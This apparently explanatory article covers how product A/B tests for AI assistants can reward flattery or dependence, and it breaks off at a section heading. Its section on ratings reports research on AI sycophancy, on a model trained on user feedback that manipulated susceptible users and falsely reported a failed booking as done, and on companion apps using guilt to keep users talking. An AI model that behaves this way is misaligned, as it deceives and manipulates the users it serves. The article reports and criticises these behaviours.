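# Whether product A/B tests reward AI assistants for short-term pleasing or for long-term influence on users

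## How a product test chooses which assistant people get

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT use these tests, alongside other checks, to decide which version everyone gets. The versions may differ in the model itself, if it has been trained further, or only in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation.

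A test that measures the ratings users give seconds after an answer can favour an assistant that flatters them. If it measures return visits over several weeks, it can favour an assistant that people find useful, but also one that they have come to depend on. The *horizon* of a choice between assistants is how far into the future an effect can lie and still count in that choice. Working out the horizon of a real product test takes care, because people use the word for at least three different stretches of time.

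### From candidate to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests candidate models for ChatGPT. A candidate first answers fixed sets of test questions. Staff then chat with it and run safety evaluations. If it still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns.

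The test therefore comes late, and a company can only choose among candidates its developers have already shaped. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to screen ten training objectives for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, and then gave real users a model trained on only one. Some of the others had drawn the simulated users into rumination or made them disclose less, and the researchers judged a live trial too risky.

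To set up the test, a company draws a sample of users and splits it at random between versions of the assistant. Each version, together with its users, is called an *arm*. In the experiments for *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the developers drew a small fraction of eligible VS Code users and divided them equally between the versions. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta typically gives each arm 10% of traffic when it tests the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each user keeps the same version from one visit to the next, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in their textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Otherwise the company could not attribute a return visit to a particular version.

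Random assignment makes the arms alike, on average, in everything except the version. Apart from chance, then, the change to the product is the only explanation left for a difference between them, which is the main attraction of the method according to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). In symbols, write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome of user $i$ under the new version and $Y_i(0)$ for the same user's outcome under the old one. The treatment effect on that user is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe it, since the user gets one version or the other, but the company can estimate the average effect over all users by subtracting one arm's mean from the other's:

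$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{new}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$$

*False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) sets out two assumptions under which this estimate is right on average. Each version comes in only one form, and the version one user gets does not affect another user's outcome. Chatbot tests probably come close to meeting the second assumption, though a person who forwards an assistant's answers to a friend in the other arm violates it slightly.

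In an invented example, a company runs a three-arm test on 30,000 users. Arm A keeps the current assistant, arm B gets a warmer system prompt, and in arm C the assistant offers to pick up unfinished tasks. The company counts how many users gave at least one thumbs-up and how many were active on the seventh day after joining the test (day-7 *retention*).

| Arm | Users | At least one thumbs-up | Active on day 7 |
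|---|---|---|---|
| A, current version | 10,000 | 1,000 (10.0%) | 4,000 (40.0%) |
| B, warmer prompt | 10,000 | 1,120 (11.2%) | 4,010 (40.1%) |
| C, picks up unfinished tasks | 10,000 | 1,005 (10.05%) | 4,150 (41.5%) |

The estimated effect of C on retention is 41.5 − 40.0 = 1.5 percentage points. Some gap would appear even if C changed nothing, because no two random groups are identical. The standard error, the typical size of such accidental gaps, is

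$$\sqrt{\frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.415 \times 0.585}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 points. The observed gap is 2.2 times as large. If C made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, about 3 times in 100. That probability is the p-value (here 0.03), and by convention a result with a p-value under 0.05 is *statistically significant*. With 1,000 users per arm and the same percentages, the p-value would be 0.49 and the company would have learned very little.

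B's lead in thumbs-ups is also significant (p = 0.006), but B has no detectable effect on retention (p = 0.89), and C has none on thumbs-ups (p = 0.91). The company would therefore choose B if it decides on ratings and C if it decides on return visits.

Statistical significance measures how sure one can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a conversational assistant with about 1,300 users per arm. The share of responses that handed a user over to a human at the user's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −4.1 to −0.9 points, which excludes zero. The "self-solve" rate rose by 5.1 points, twice as much, but its interval ran from −2 to +12, so the developers could not claim an improvement.

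Teams also look at many metrics at once, and one in twenty will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. The GitHub Copilot developers calculate each p-value separately and don't adjust for this. Zhu and colleagues, who tracked 22 user behaviours, expected about one false positive and corrected for it.

A company decides whether to release a new version by applying a *launch criterion* to these figures, which may be a fixed rule or somebody's judgement. Meta's primary indicators of success are the percentage gains in two engagement metrics. For Copilot, one aim was to replace two models with one while keeping a set of guardrail metrics steady, including accepted suggestions and recurring engagement. Some companies combine their metrics into a single "overall evaluation criterion". Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that choosing one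 is hard because short-term changes in a metric may not predict the long-term effect. Judgement can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model because users had reacted well to it, despite some testers' unease, and withdrew it within days for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with and flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant.

### Three horizons

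The most visible period is the *test window*, during which the company collects the outcomes it will use to decide. The second is the metric's look-ahead, the time between something the assistant does and the outcome that counts for or against it. This can span one response, one session, or the time until a user returns the next week. The third is the period over which the company keeps selecting assistants, using the winner of one test as the baseline for the next.

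A test's window can be much longer than its metric's look-ahead. In a 14-day test that measures the thumbs-up rate, each rating concerns a single answer and may arrive a second after the user has read it. Running the test for the full 14 days collects more ratings and reduces the standard error, but it doesn't extend the look-ahead. If the metric is day-14 retention, each user supplies one yes or no, two weeks after first meeting the new version. The window only limits how long the look-ahead can be. No outcome collected in 14 days can directly show an effect on day 30, and a user who joins the test on day 10 can contribute a few days of data at most. A company that cares about day 30 has to predict it, for instance with a *surrogate index*, which predicts a long-run outcome from short-run measurements.

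Because users keep the same version throughout the test, a thumbs-up on day 14 comes from someone who has used it for almost two weeks. If those two weeks changed what the person likes or expects, the change will show in the rating. A one-second metric therefore picks up some slow effects in a long test. But if the company averages over responses, the metric picks up these effects only in people who still use the assistant, since those who have left no longer give ratings.

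Real tests often carry several look-aheads at once. A search-engine test in *SERM* (2026) found that a new relevance model cut negative feedback from users by 1.2% (p = 0.0001) and raised 14-day retention by 0.036% (p = 0.028). In the live test of Ash, the window was three weeks and the furthest retention metric looked seven days ahead. With about 6,700 users per arm, the new model raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 points (p = 0.012) and the share who came back at any time in the first seven days by 2.60 points (p = 0.0015). (That is a looser definition than day-7 retention in the example above, which counts only people active on the seventh day itself.)

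Meta's tests show the third stretch of time. Nie and colleagues describe eight successive versions of a social chat model between August 2024 and April 2025. Each went through a test with a one-week readout. One of the two metrics, "engagement breadth", is the average over users of the share of periods in that week in which the user was engaged. With $B_{\text{new}}$ and $B_{\text{old}}$ for this average in the two arms, the "lift" is the gain as a percentage of the old version's figure:

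$$\frac{B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}}{B_{\text{old}}} \times 100\%$$

Seven of the eight versions had a positive lift over the version then in use, the largest being 8.8%. Each comparison covered only one week, so it could not measure an effect that first appears in a user's second month, even though selection went on for about nine months. But small gains in the same direction add up, and after nine months the assistant may differ from the original far more than any two consecutive versions differed from each other. The researchers report that engagement rose strongly over the period, but caution that model updates do not account for all of the increase.

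### Approval, influence and usefulness

A metric with a short look-ahead mostly captures *immediate approval*, a user's reaction to a response or conversation when it happens. For example, a user shares a poem, the assistant calls it remarkable, and the user clicks the thumbs-up but has forgotten the exchange by evening. *Lasting influence* is a change in a user's habits, preferences or reliance that persists after the conversation that caused it. For example, someone who used to write difficult emails alone may, after a month of ready-made drafts, no longer start one without the assistant, even if no single draft pleased them much.

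Some behaviour both pleases users in the short term and influences them in the long term. An assistant that takes the user's side in every quarrel with a partner may earn a thumbs-up that night, and over some months the user may get into the habit of bringing quarrels to the assistant instead of to a friend. Lasting influence can also be good, as when an assistant gets a language learner to practise for ten minutes a day.

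People can also come back to an assistant for reasons that involve neither short-term pleasing nor long-term influence. A bookkeeper opens it at the end of each quarter because she has a new question about the tax rules and last quarter's answer was right. She had the need before she had the assistant, she would switch to a better tool tomorrow, and without it she would lose half an hour on the tax office's website. She returns only because the assistant is useful, but she counts the same in a retention figure as a user who returns because he no longer trusts his own judgement.

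OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also contrasts long-term usefulness with whether users liked an answer in the moment. Measuring long-term usefulness does look further ahead, but a longer time frame does not by itself distinguish usefulness from dependence.

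In the Ash test, retention rose, but active minutes per user did not change significantly (−3.0%, p = 0.29) and sessions became 19% shorter. One would hardly expect this from a chatbot that simply keeps people talking. Users more often voiced an insight or reported doing something rewarding. They also agreed with the assistant and praised it more. Zhu and colleagues could not measure depressive symptoms at that scale, so the case that the extra visits helped people rests on other studies, in which heavier use was associated with improvement.

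### How long and how often companies test

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop about experiments. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, which is at least 27 new tests a day on average.

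A typical test lasts from 3 days to 3 months, depending on how quickly the product's users show a change. A social media platform may need less than a week, and a travel site much longer. Most tests take two weeks or less, a finding the workshop paper takes from *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), which pooled the experience of thirteen organisations. But at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, and one of these tests, a Facebook experiment on notifications, lasted over a year.

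The workshop participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes, which they track by the quarter or the year, and that tests long enough to observe those outcomes directly are not feasible. Companies therefore run short tests and extrapolate. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the Chinese platform WeChat, points out that new features and recommendation algorithms usually persist long after launch, while the decision to launch them often rests on short-term results. According to the workshop participants, estimated effects are also only one input to that decision, alongside costs and benefits that the aggregate metrics leave out.

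All of this describes online platforms in general. The central case in the workshop paper is a change to a ranking algorithm, where a company has seven days of clicks, likes and return visits and wants to know the effect six months later on *daily active users*, the number of different people who use the product each day. Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist" for chatbots, with changes to the model or the system prompt instead of the ranking. The one-week tests at Meta and the three-week test at Slingshot AI fit the durations Sigerson and colleagues report, but two companies are weak evidence about a whole industry, and the paper gives no count of experiments on chatbots.

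## Test length: which effects a short test can see

A company tests a new version of its assistant for a week and finds that daily use has gone up by 1%. After launch, the gain may last, shrink, grow or turn into a loss. The outcome depends on why people used the assistant more, and the company usually has to decide whether to launch before it can find out.

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

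Users often take more interest in a feature just because it is new. Huang and colleagues call this a *novelty effect*. The company measures a large gain at first, but the gain shrinks as users get used to the feature. In the opposite pattern, which they call a *primacy effect*, users benefit from a feature only once they know it well, so the gain starts small and grows. A chatbot's new tone of voice could plausibly produce a novelty effect, and a memory of past conversations a primacy effect.

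Pinterest put badges (small numbers that show something new is waiting) on its app icon, and daily active users soon rose by 7%. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect fell to 2.5% over the experiment, which ran for more than a year, so almost two thirds of the early gain was temporary. The rest looks like a change of habit. A former Pinterest engineer, quoted in the Japanese post *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), wrote that badges turned people who would have become marginal or dormant users into casual or core ones.

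Most participants in the workshop on long-term evaluation thought novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them, which helps only if the novelty wears off within those days.

The effect of a change can grow during a test, as it did at Facebook. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead of one ranked by how likely they were to click, like or comment on each post. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, time spent on Facebook fell by 20% on average over three months. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain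 the whole gap. Still, because time spent kept falling in 2018, the 3% figure underestimated the loss.

Effects on return visits are especially slow to settle. When YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. Products with monthly subscriptions are even harder to test, because many people decide whether to stay only when their renewal comes up. That presumably applies to paid chatbot plans too.

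### A half-life of one month

The workshop participants estimated that, on social media, a change in ranking can affect daily active users with a "half-life" of around a month, meaning that the effect takes about a month to reach half its final size. This estimate comes from practitioners' experience, and Sigerson and colleagues publish no data to support it.

If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the share that has developed after $t$ days is

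$$1 - 2^{-t/30},$$

which gives 15% on day 7, 28% on day 14 and 50% on day 30. The exponential shape is an assumption, though Google found that a curve of this kind fits its experiments with the number of ads well. Some effects are slower still. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect after two months. On an exponential curve, that implies a half-life of at least two months.

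The delay can decide which version wins. In the following invented example, a company compares two new versions of an assistant with the current one. The flattering version raises daily use by 1% at once, and the gain halves every 14 days as people tire of the praise. The habit-forming version starts with no gain at all and builds towards 1% with a half-life of 30 days. After $t$ days the two effects, in percent, are

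$$F(t) = 2^{-t/14} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/30}.$$

| Days since users joined | Flattering, on that day | Habit-forming, on that day | Flattering, average so far | Habit-forming, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71% | 0.15% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| 14 | 0.50% | 0.28% | 0.72% | 0.15% |
| 30 | 0.23% | 0.50% | 0.52% | 0.28% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 0.75% | 0.32% | 0.46% |

If the company compares the versions on the last day of the test, the habit-former wins once the test lasts longer than about 20 days. If it averages daily use over the whole test, the habit-former wins only after about 47 days, because the average includes the early days, when flattery was strong. So a company that runs a 30-day test could pick either version depending on how it measures use, regardless of what it wants from its assistant. Discarding the first three days wouldn't change much, since the flattering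 version still has 86% of its initial effect on day 3.

All of this depends on the invented half-lives. The habit-former would already lead on day 8 if the appeal of flattery halved every three days, but it would catch up and never lead if that appeal didn't fade.

### How many users a slow effect needs

The example so far leaves out chance. A company that stops after a week also has to distinguish a 0.15% gain from a chance difference between the two groups, and detecting a small effect takes many more users than detecting a large one.

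The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if there is an effect of a certain size. Companies often aim for 80%. With $n$ users per arm and an outcome whose variance between users is $\sigma^2$, the standard error of the difference between two arms is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the true difference $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for $n$ gives a common rule of thumb:

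$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose that 40% of users are active on a given day, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A 1% gain would raise the share to 40.4%, so $\delta = 0.004$ and the company needs 240,000 users per arm. The required number of users is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If only 15% of the effect has developed by day 7, the company needs $1/0.15^2 \approx 45$ times as many users, or almost 11 million per arm, which is more than the entire user base of a platform with 10 million monthly users.

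Waiting is cheaper. The factor drops from 45 to 13 on day 14 and to 4 on day 30.

The flattering version's effect is easier to detect in the first week. It is still 0.71% on day 7, which takes 480,000 users per arm to detect. With that many users, the company would get a significant result 80% of the time for the flattering version and about 9% of the time for the habit-former. It would most likely conclude that one version works and the other does nothing. Kohavi (2022), who ran experiments at Microsoft, calls experiments with low power untrustworthy and advises against sharing "interesting" results from them. But the same test can have enough power for a fast effect and far too little for a slow one, and a company that checks power only for the fast effect won't notice that the test is likely to miss the slow one.

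### Experiments that changed direction

If an effect only grows or fades over time, a short test at least shows its direction correctly. A change that looks good at first and does harm later is more worrying.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, tracked day by day how engagement changed when search results got worse. For 47 days in early 2011, they deliberately gave about half of the 2.2 million users in their experiment worse results by using an older ranking model. Sigerson and colleagues identify the search engine as Bing.

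Users were less successful from the start. Fewer searches ended with a click on a page where the user stayed for more than 30 seconds, and users needed more searches per session (3.66 against 3.57 on the first day). But the number of sessions per user rose for three days before it began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company that judged by sessions and stopped on day 3 would have preferred the worse search engine, because people who can't find something search again.

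Over the whole experiment, users given deliberately worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, only 0.335% fewer than the 4.515 days for other users (p = 0.004). With a tenth as many users, a difference of this size would have had a p-value of about 0.36. The time between users' first and last active day did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that more people had left for good.

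Many users saw few of the bad results, since the top few links often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 10,000 people who first made a badly affected search after the third week. Until then the two groups had behaved alike. Within a few days, those with the worse ranking had 5% fewer sessions than the other group, and the gap peaked at 20%. They searched more than the other group for about a week, then less. The share of their searches that were "navigational", such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook, rose from around 40% to as much as 64%. Song and colleagues conclude that people had gradually lost confidence in the engine.

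In three other experiments, the effects reversed over time. Facebook kept a random group of users, a *holdout*, on a feed with fewer of the filters that push down low-quality posts. Most of the impact came from switching off the filters against clickbait and "ad farms". After one month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and, as Cunningham and colleagues report, risen above that of a holdout. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

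In each of these three cases, a two-week test would probably have favoured the version that did worse in the end, but the published accounts give little detail. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the two-year decline at Facebook, and a feed and its filters can change a great deal in two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in many long experiments, what is being compared changes during the test.

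### How often effects reverse

Most of the workshop participants, who run experiments for a living, did not consider reversals a common problem and thought the public literature overstates them because a reversal makes a better story. Google has found that a short-run effect usually has the same direction as the long-run one. Microsoft's experimenters wrote in 2012 that they could find no experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. That standard excludes any test in which the first week's gain was too small to be significant, even if the third week showed a clear loss, so the experiment with degraded search results may not have counted.

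The largest published comparison is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,098 arms from Netflix's tests of the algorithms that personalize what members see. The researchers used the first 14 days of a metric to predict each arm's daily average over 63 days, then compared the statistical verdict from the prediction with the verdict from the actual 63-day data. The two verdicts agreed in about 95% of cases, and the predictions never supported launching an arm that the 63-day data showed to be significantly harmful.

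This is good evidence that gross mistakes are rare, but the 95% is high partly because most changes had no clear effect at either point. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so calling every arm inconclusive would have been right about 79% of the time. The prediction was weaker where it mattered, in choosing which arms to launch. Launching on the prediction would have included 65% of the arms that deserved a launch on the 63-day result, and 79% of the arms launched would have deserved it. The 95% also seems inconsistent with the paper's other figures. About 21% of the 63-day results were significant but only 13.5% of the predictions were, so the verdicts must have differed for at least 7.5% of the arms.

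The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the 14-day and 63-day results are more likely to agree. Suppose a version raises use by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for the next seven. Its 63-day average is still positive (about +0.07%), even though the version lowered use for most of the test.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix should prefer short tests even though they miss some good changes. If a two-week test finds 65% of the improvements, the company can make up the loss by running about 53% more tests, and shorter tests free up more than enough capacity for that. Zhang and colleagues assume that the effects of different changes add up and that extra tests take few resources. They also treat all missed improvements as interchangeable. If short tests mostly miss improvements that take longer to show an effect, running more of them will bring in more fast improvements,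 and the product will drift towards changes that work quickly. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the missed changes were slower than the rest.

Nobody can say how often reversals happen across the industry, because the evidence comes from an unrepresentative selection of tests. Most tests stop within two weeks, too early to record a reversal in the second month. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large in either direction, so long-running ones rarely have dramatic effects. Teams are most likely to drop obviously bad versions early, which leaves more long-run evidence about changes that began well than about changes that began badly. Long holdouts are expensive, so companies reserve them for their most important changes. Someone must then decide that a result is worth publishing, which probably inflates the number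 of reversals in print, while stopping tests early hides some that would have happened. Sigerson and colleagues believe reversals are rare but acknowledge that systematic public evidence for this is scarce.

### Why quality is the exception

The workshop participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common. The first is "hyper monetization" in games, where a company gets more money out of players and then loses them. The second is certain price tests on travel sites, where a short test includes only some of the people who will eventually book a given night. The third, and the relevant one for chatbots, is a change to the quality or relevance of content. All four reversals above are of this third kind, at least if irrelevant notifications count as low-quality content.

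Quality is different because the same item can attract people and disappoint them. Many participants in the earlier workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarize had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, and considered them large. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. People click in response to a single headline, but they decide whether to open the app tomorrow based on their opinion of the whole product, which they form over many visits. Lowering quality can therefore increase clicks right away while slowly reducing how often people return.

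To put invented numbers on it, suppose that more clickbait raises activity by 0.4% immediately and permanently, but also causes a loss that builds towards 0.8% with a half-life of 30 days. The net effect in percent is

$$0.4 - 0.8\left(1 - 2^{-t/30}\right).$$

The net effect is still a gain of 0.18% on day 14, reaches zero on day 30, and ends at −0.4%. The effect reverses only if the slow loss is larger than the quick gain. If the loss were only 0.3%, the company would see an ordinary fading effect, from 0.4% to 0.1%.

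Flattery may work like clickbait, with a quick gain and a slow loss, but the reasoning here is inference, because the experiments above concern feeds, videos and search results. The quick gain seems likely because people enjoy praise. Any slow loss depends on whether users notice that the praise was worth little. A programmer whose assistant approves a faulty design will find out when the program crashes, perhaps the same afternoon, and may trust the assistant less from then on. That would resemble the search experiment, where people could tell whether they had found the page they wanted.

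Someone who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother gets no such test. If the assistant takes his side and the quarrel drags on for years, he can easily blame his brother. Flattery in conversations like this may never drive users away, even slowly, and might even bring them back. If so, a longer test would correct the flattery that does get tested, but would leave this kind alone or reward it.

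The search experiment also suggests that counts of daily users could miss a loss of trust. People who had stopped trusting the engine used it more for easy tasks. Similarly, a user who has recognized an assistant's flattery might still count as a daily active user because she asks it for recipes every day, but take her important decisions elsewhere.

### When the group of users changes

In all the cases so far, someone's reaction changes over time, but a short test can also mislead when each user's reaction stays the same. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model in which only the set of remaining users changes.

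In the model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and each existing user leaves for good at the end of a period with probability $(1-q)(1-e)$, where $q$ is the quality of the user's recommendations and $e$ is a hidden trait that makes some users more loyal than others. The system can distinguish two segments of users. Under the old algorithm, the "high" segment gets recommendations of quality 0.75 and the "low" segment 0.25. Eventually, as many users leave each period as arrive, so the number of users stays constant.

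A developer now tries an algorithm that raises quality for the low segment by 75%, to about 0.44, and lowers it for the high segment by 6.25%, to about 0.70. The table shows the results, calculated from Ma's equations. User counts are in multiples of the number of users who arrive each period.

| Segment | Users at the start | Leaving per period, old algorithm | Leaving in the test period, new algorithm | Users in the long run, new algorithm |
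|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 4.49 |
| Low | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.37 |
| Both | 7.11 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 6.86 |

In a one-period test, the new algorithm looks better because fewer users leave (13.6% instead of 14.1%) and average recommendation quality rises. But in the long run, the platform ends up with 3.5% fewer users and lower average quality than if it had changed nothing. In Ma's simulation of a full launch, the number of users rises for two periods and doesn't fall below the old level until the seventh.

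The delay occurs because members of the high segment stay for a long time. Equal numbers of users join each segment, but the high segment is three times as large, and a slightly higher rate of leaving takes many periods to shrink it substantially. The low segment turns over quickly and responds to its better recommendations almost at once. A test on today's users therefore measures most of the gain but only the beginning of the loss.

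Both of the test's metrics are wrong in this way only if the percentage improvement for the low segment is more than nine times the percentage loss for the high one, which is a fairly narrow condition. Ma has no field data, and the model assumes a mature product whose users can leave freely, whereas many real systems change too often to settle into any long-run state. Still, a chatbot could plausibly be in this position. A warmer, more flattering version might delight new users and mildly irritate people who have used the assistant for work every day for two years, in which case a short test would show the delight first.

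The people in a test can also be a poor sample of those the launch will affect. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments over-represent very active users and leave out anyone who doesn't open the product during the test. For example, a bookkeeper who uses her assistant on one day each quarter has about a one in thirteen chance of being included in a one-week test.

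## The choice of metric: ratings, conversation length and return visits

A company can act only on the outcomes it measures, however long the test runs. The table lists common metrics from the shortest time horizon to the longest, with an invented example of how each could improve while the assistant serves users worse.

| Metric | Look-ahead | How it can improve while users are served worse |
|---|---|---|
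| Thumbs-up rate, side-by-side preferences | Seconds | The assistant praises a weak business plan |
| Regenerated responses (fewer is better) | Seconds | It states a wrong date so confidently that nobody asks again |
| Conversation length | Minutes or hours | It spreads one answer over three messages |
| Sessions per user | Days or weeks | The first answer didn't work, so the user has to come back |
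| Day-N retention | N days | The user no longer trusts his own judgement |
| Daily active users (DAU) | Up to months | Reminders bring people back for a minute a day |

### Ratings

People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so ratings favour answers that look right and feel pleasant. In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. This controls for differences between topics and users, but the user still chooses before finding out which answer works.

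In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing users. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. At first, the model behaved well in nearly all of them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who said they wanted to steal or take drugs. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model claimed that the booking had gone through.

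In another of their settings, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who tried it would enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. A metric that extends only one turn ahead can therefore reward lasting influence, since someone who starts smoking may still smoke long after the conversation.

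Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic for most people. But in the conversations about drugs and theft, they also found that a model can pick out the people who respond to manipulation. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An A/B test that averages ratings over all users would probably miss the harm too.

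The researchers tried training over up to ten steps and found that longer horizons did not make the behaviour significantly worse. However, this training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer horizons are safer.

Later evidence from real users is milder so far. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can put a heart on a response. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions to reward the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, a version with a small weight on the heart reward received 9.7% more hearts than the version without it. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28%.

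The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts went up. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot kept ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people give hearts when they say goodbye. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since few users give hearts to a refusal.

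Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The analysis controls for first-day usage, but people who give hearts may simply like chatbots more. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. If the share counts hearts per message, a 28% increase from one heart per thousand messages adds 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

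Hearts are still a practical metric because Meta could estimate a new version's effect on them before any user saw it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at which real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, get a thumbs-up. Users rated conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, more favourably than average. Where the distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were still above average if it affected the user's beliefs, but well below average if it affected their value judgements or actions.

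One possible reason is that people notice the results of a bad decision but not a false belief. This is a guess, since users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. It fits the earlier example of the man who fell out with his brother and may never learn that the assistant's support was unwarranted.

Training on ratings selects for behaviour much more strongly than an A/B test, which only chooses between existing versions. But if one version flatters or manipulates users a little more than another, a test based on ratings may well favour it. OpenAI found a similar effect in training, where a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

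### Conversation length

Some chatbots let users discard a response and generate another. If users do this less often, the responses may have improved, but users may also have accepted mistakes or given up and left.

Conversation length is also ambiguous, because people talk for longer when they enjoy a conversation, but also when the assistant hasn't answered their question or makes it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app used a manipulative tactic, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss.

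The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the increase was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that measured conversation length would have counted the tactics as a success, but it might have rejected them if it had measured retention and people had left as they said they would. The experiment did not check whether they did.

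Longer conversations can also accompany serious harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human readers' labels 78% of the time. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. It was more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

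These are correlations. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations that were going to be long anyway. The sample is also tiny and consists of people who came to harm, so it doesn't show how common such conversations are.

A few very long conversations can dominate the average length. In these logs, the median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, and some of the people having the very long conversations were losing touch with reality. A company that looked only at the mean could mistake a change in a few troubled users' conversations for a modest improvement for everyone.

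### Sessions per user

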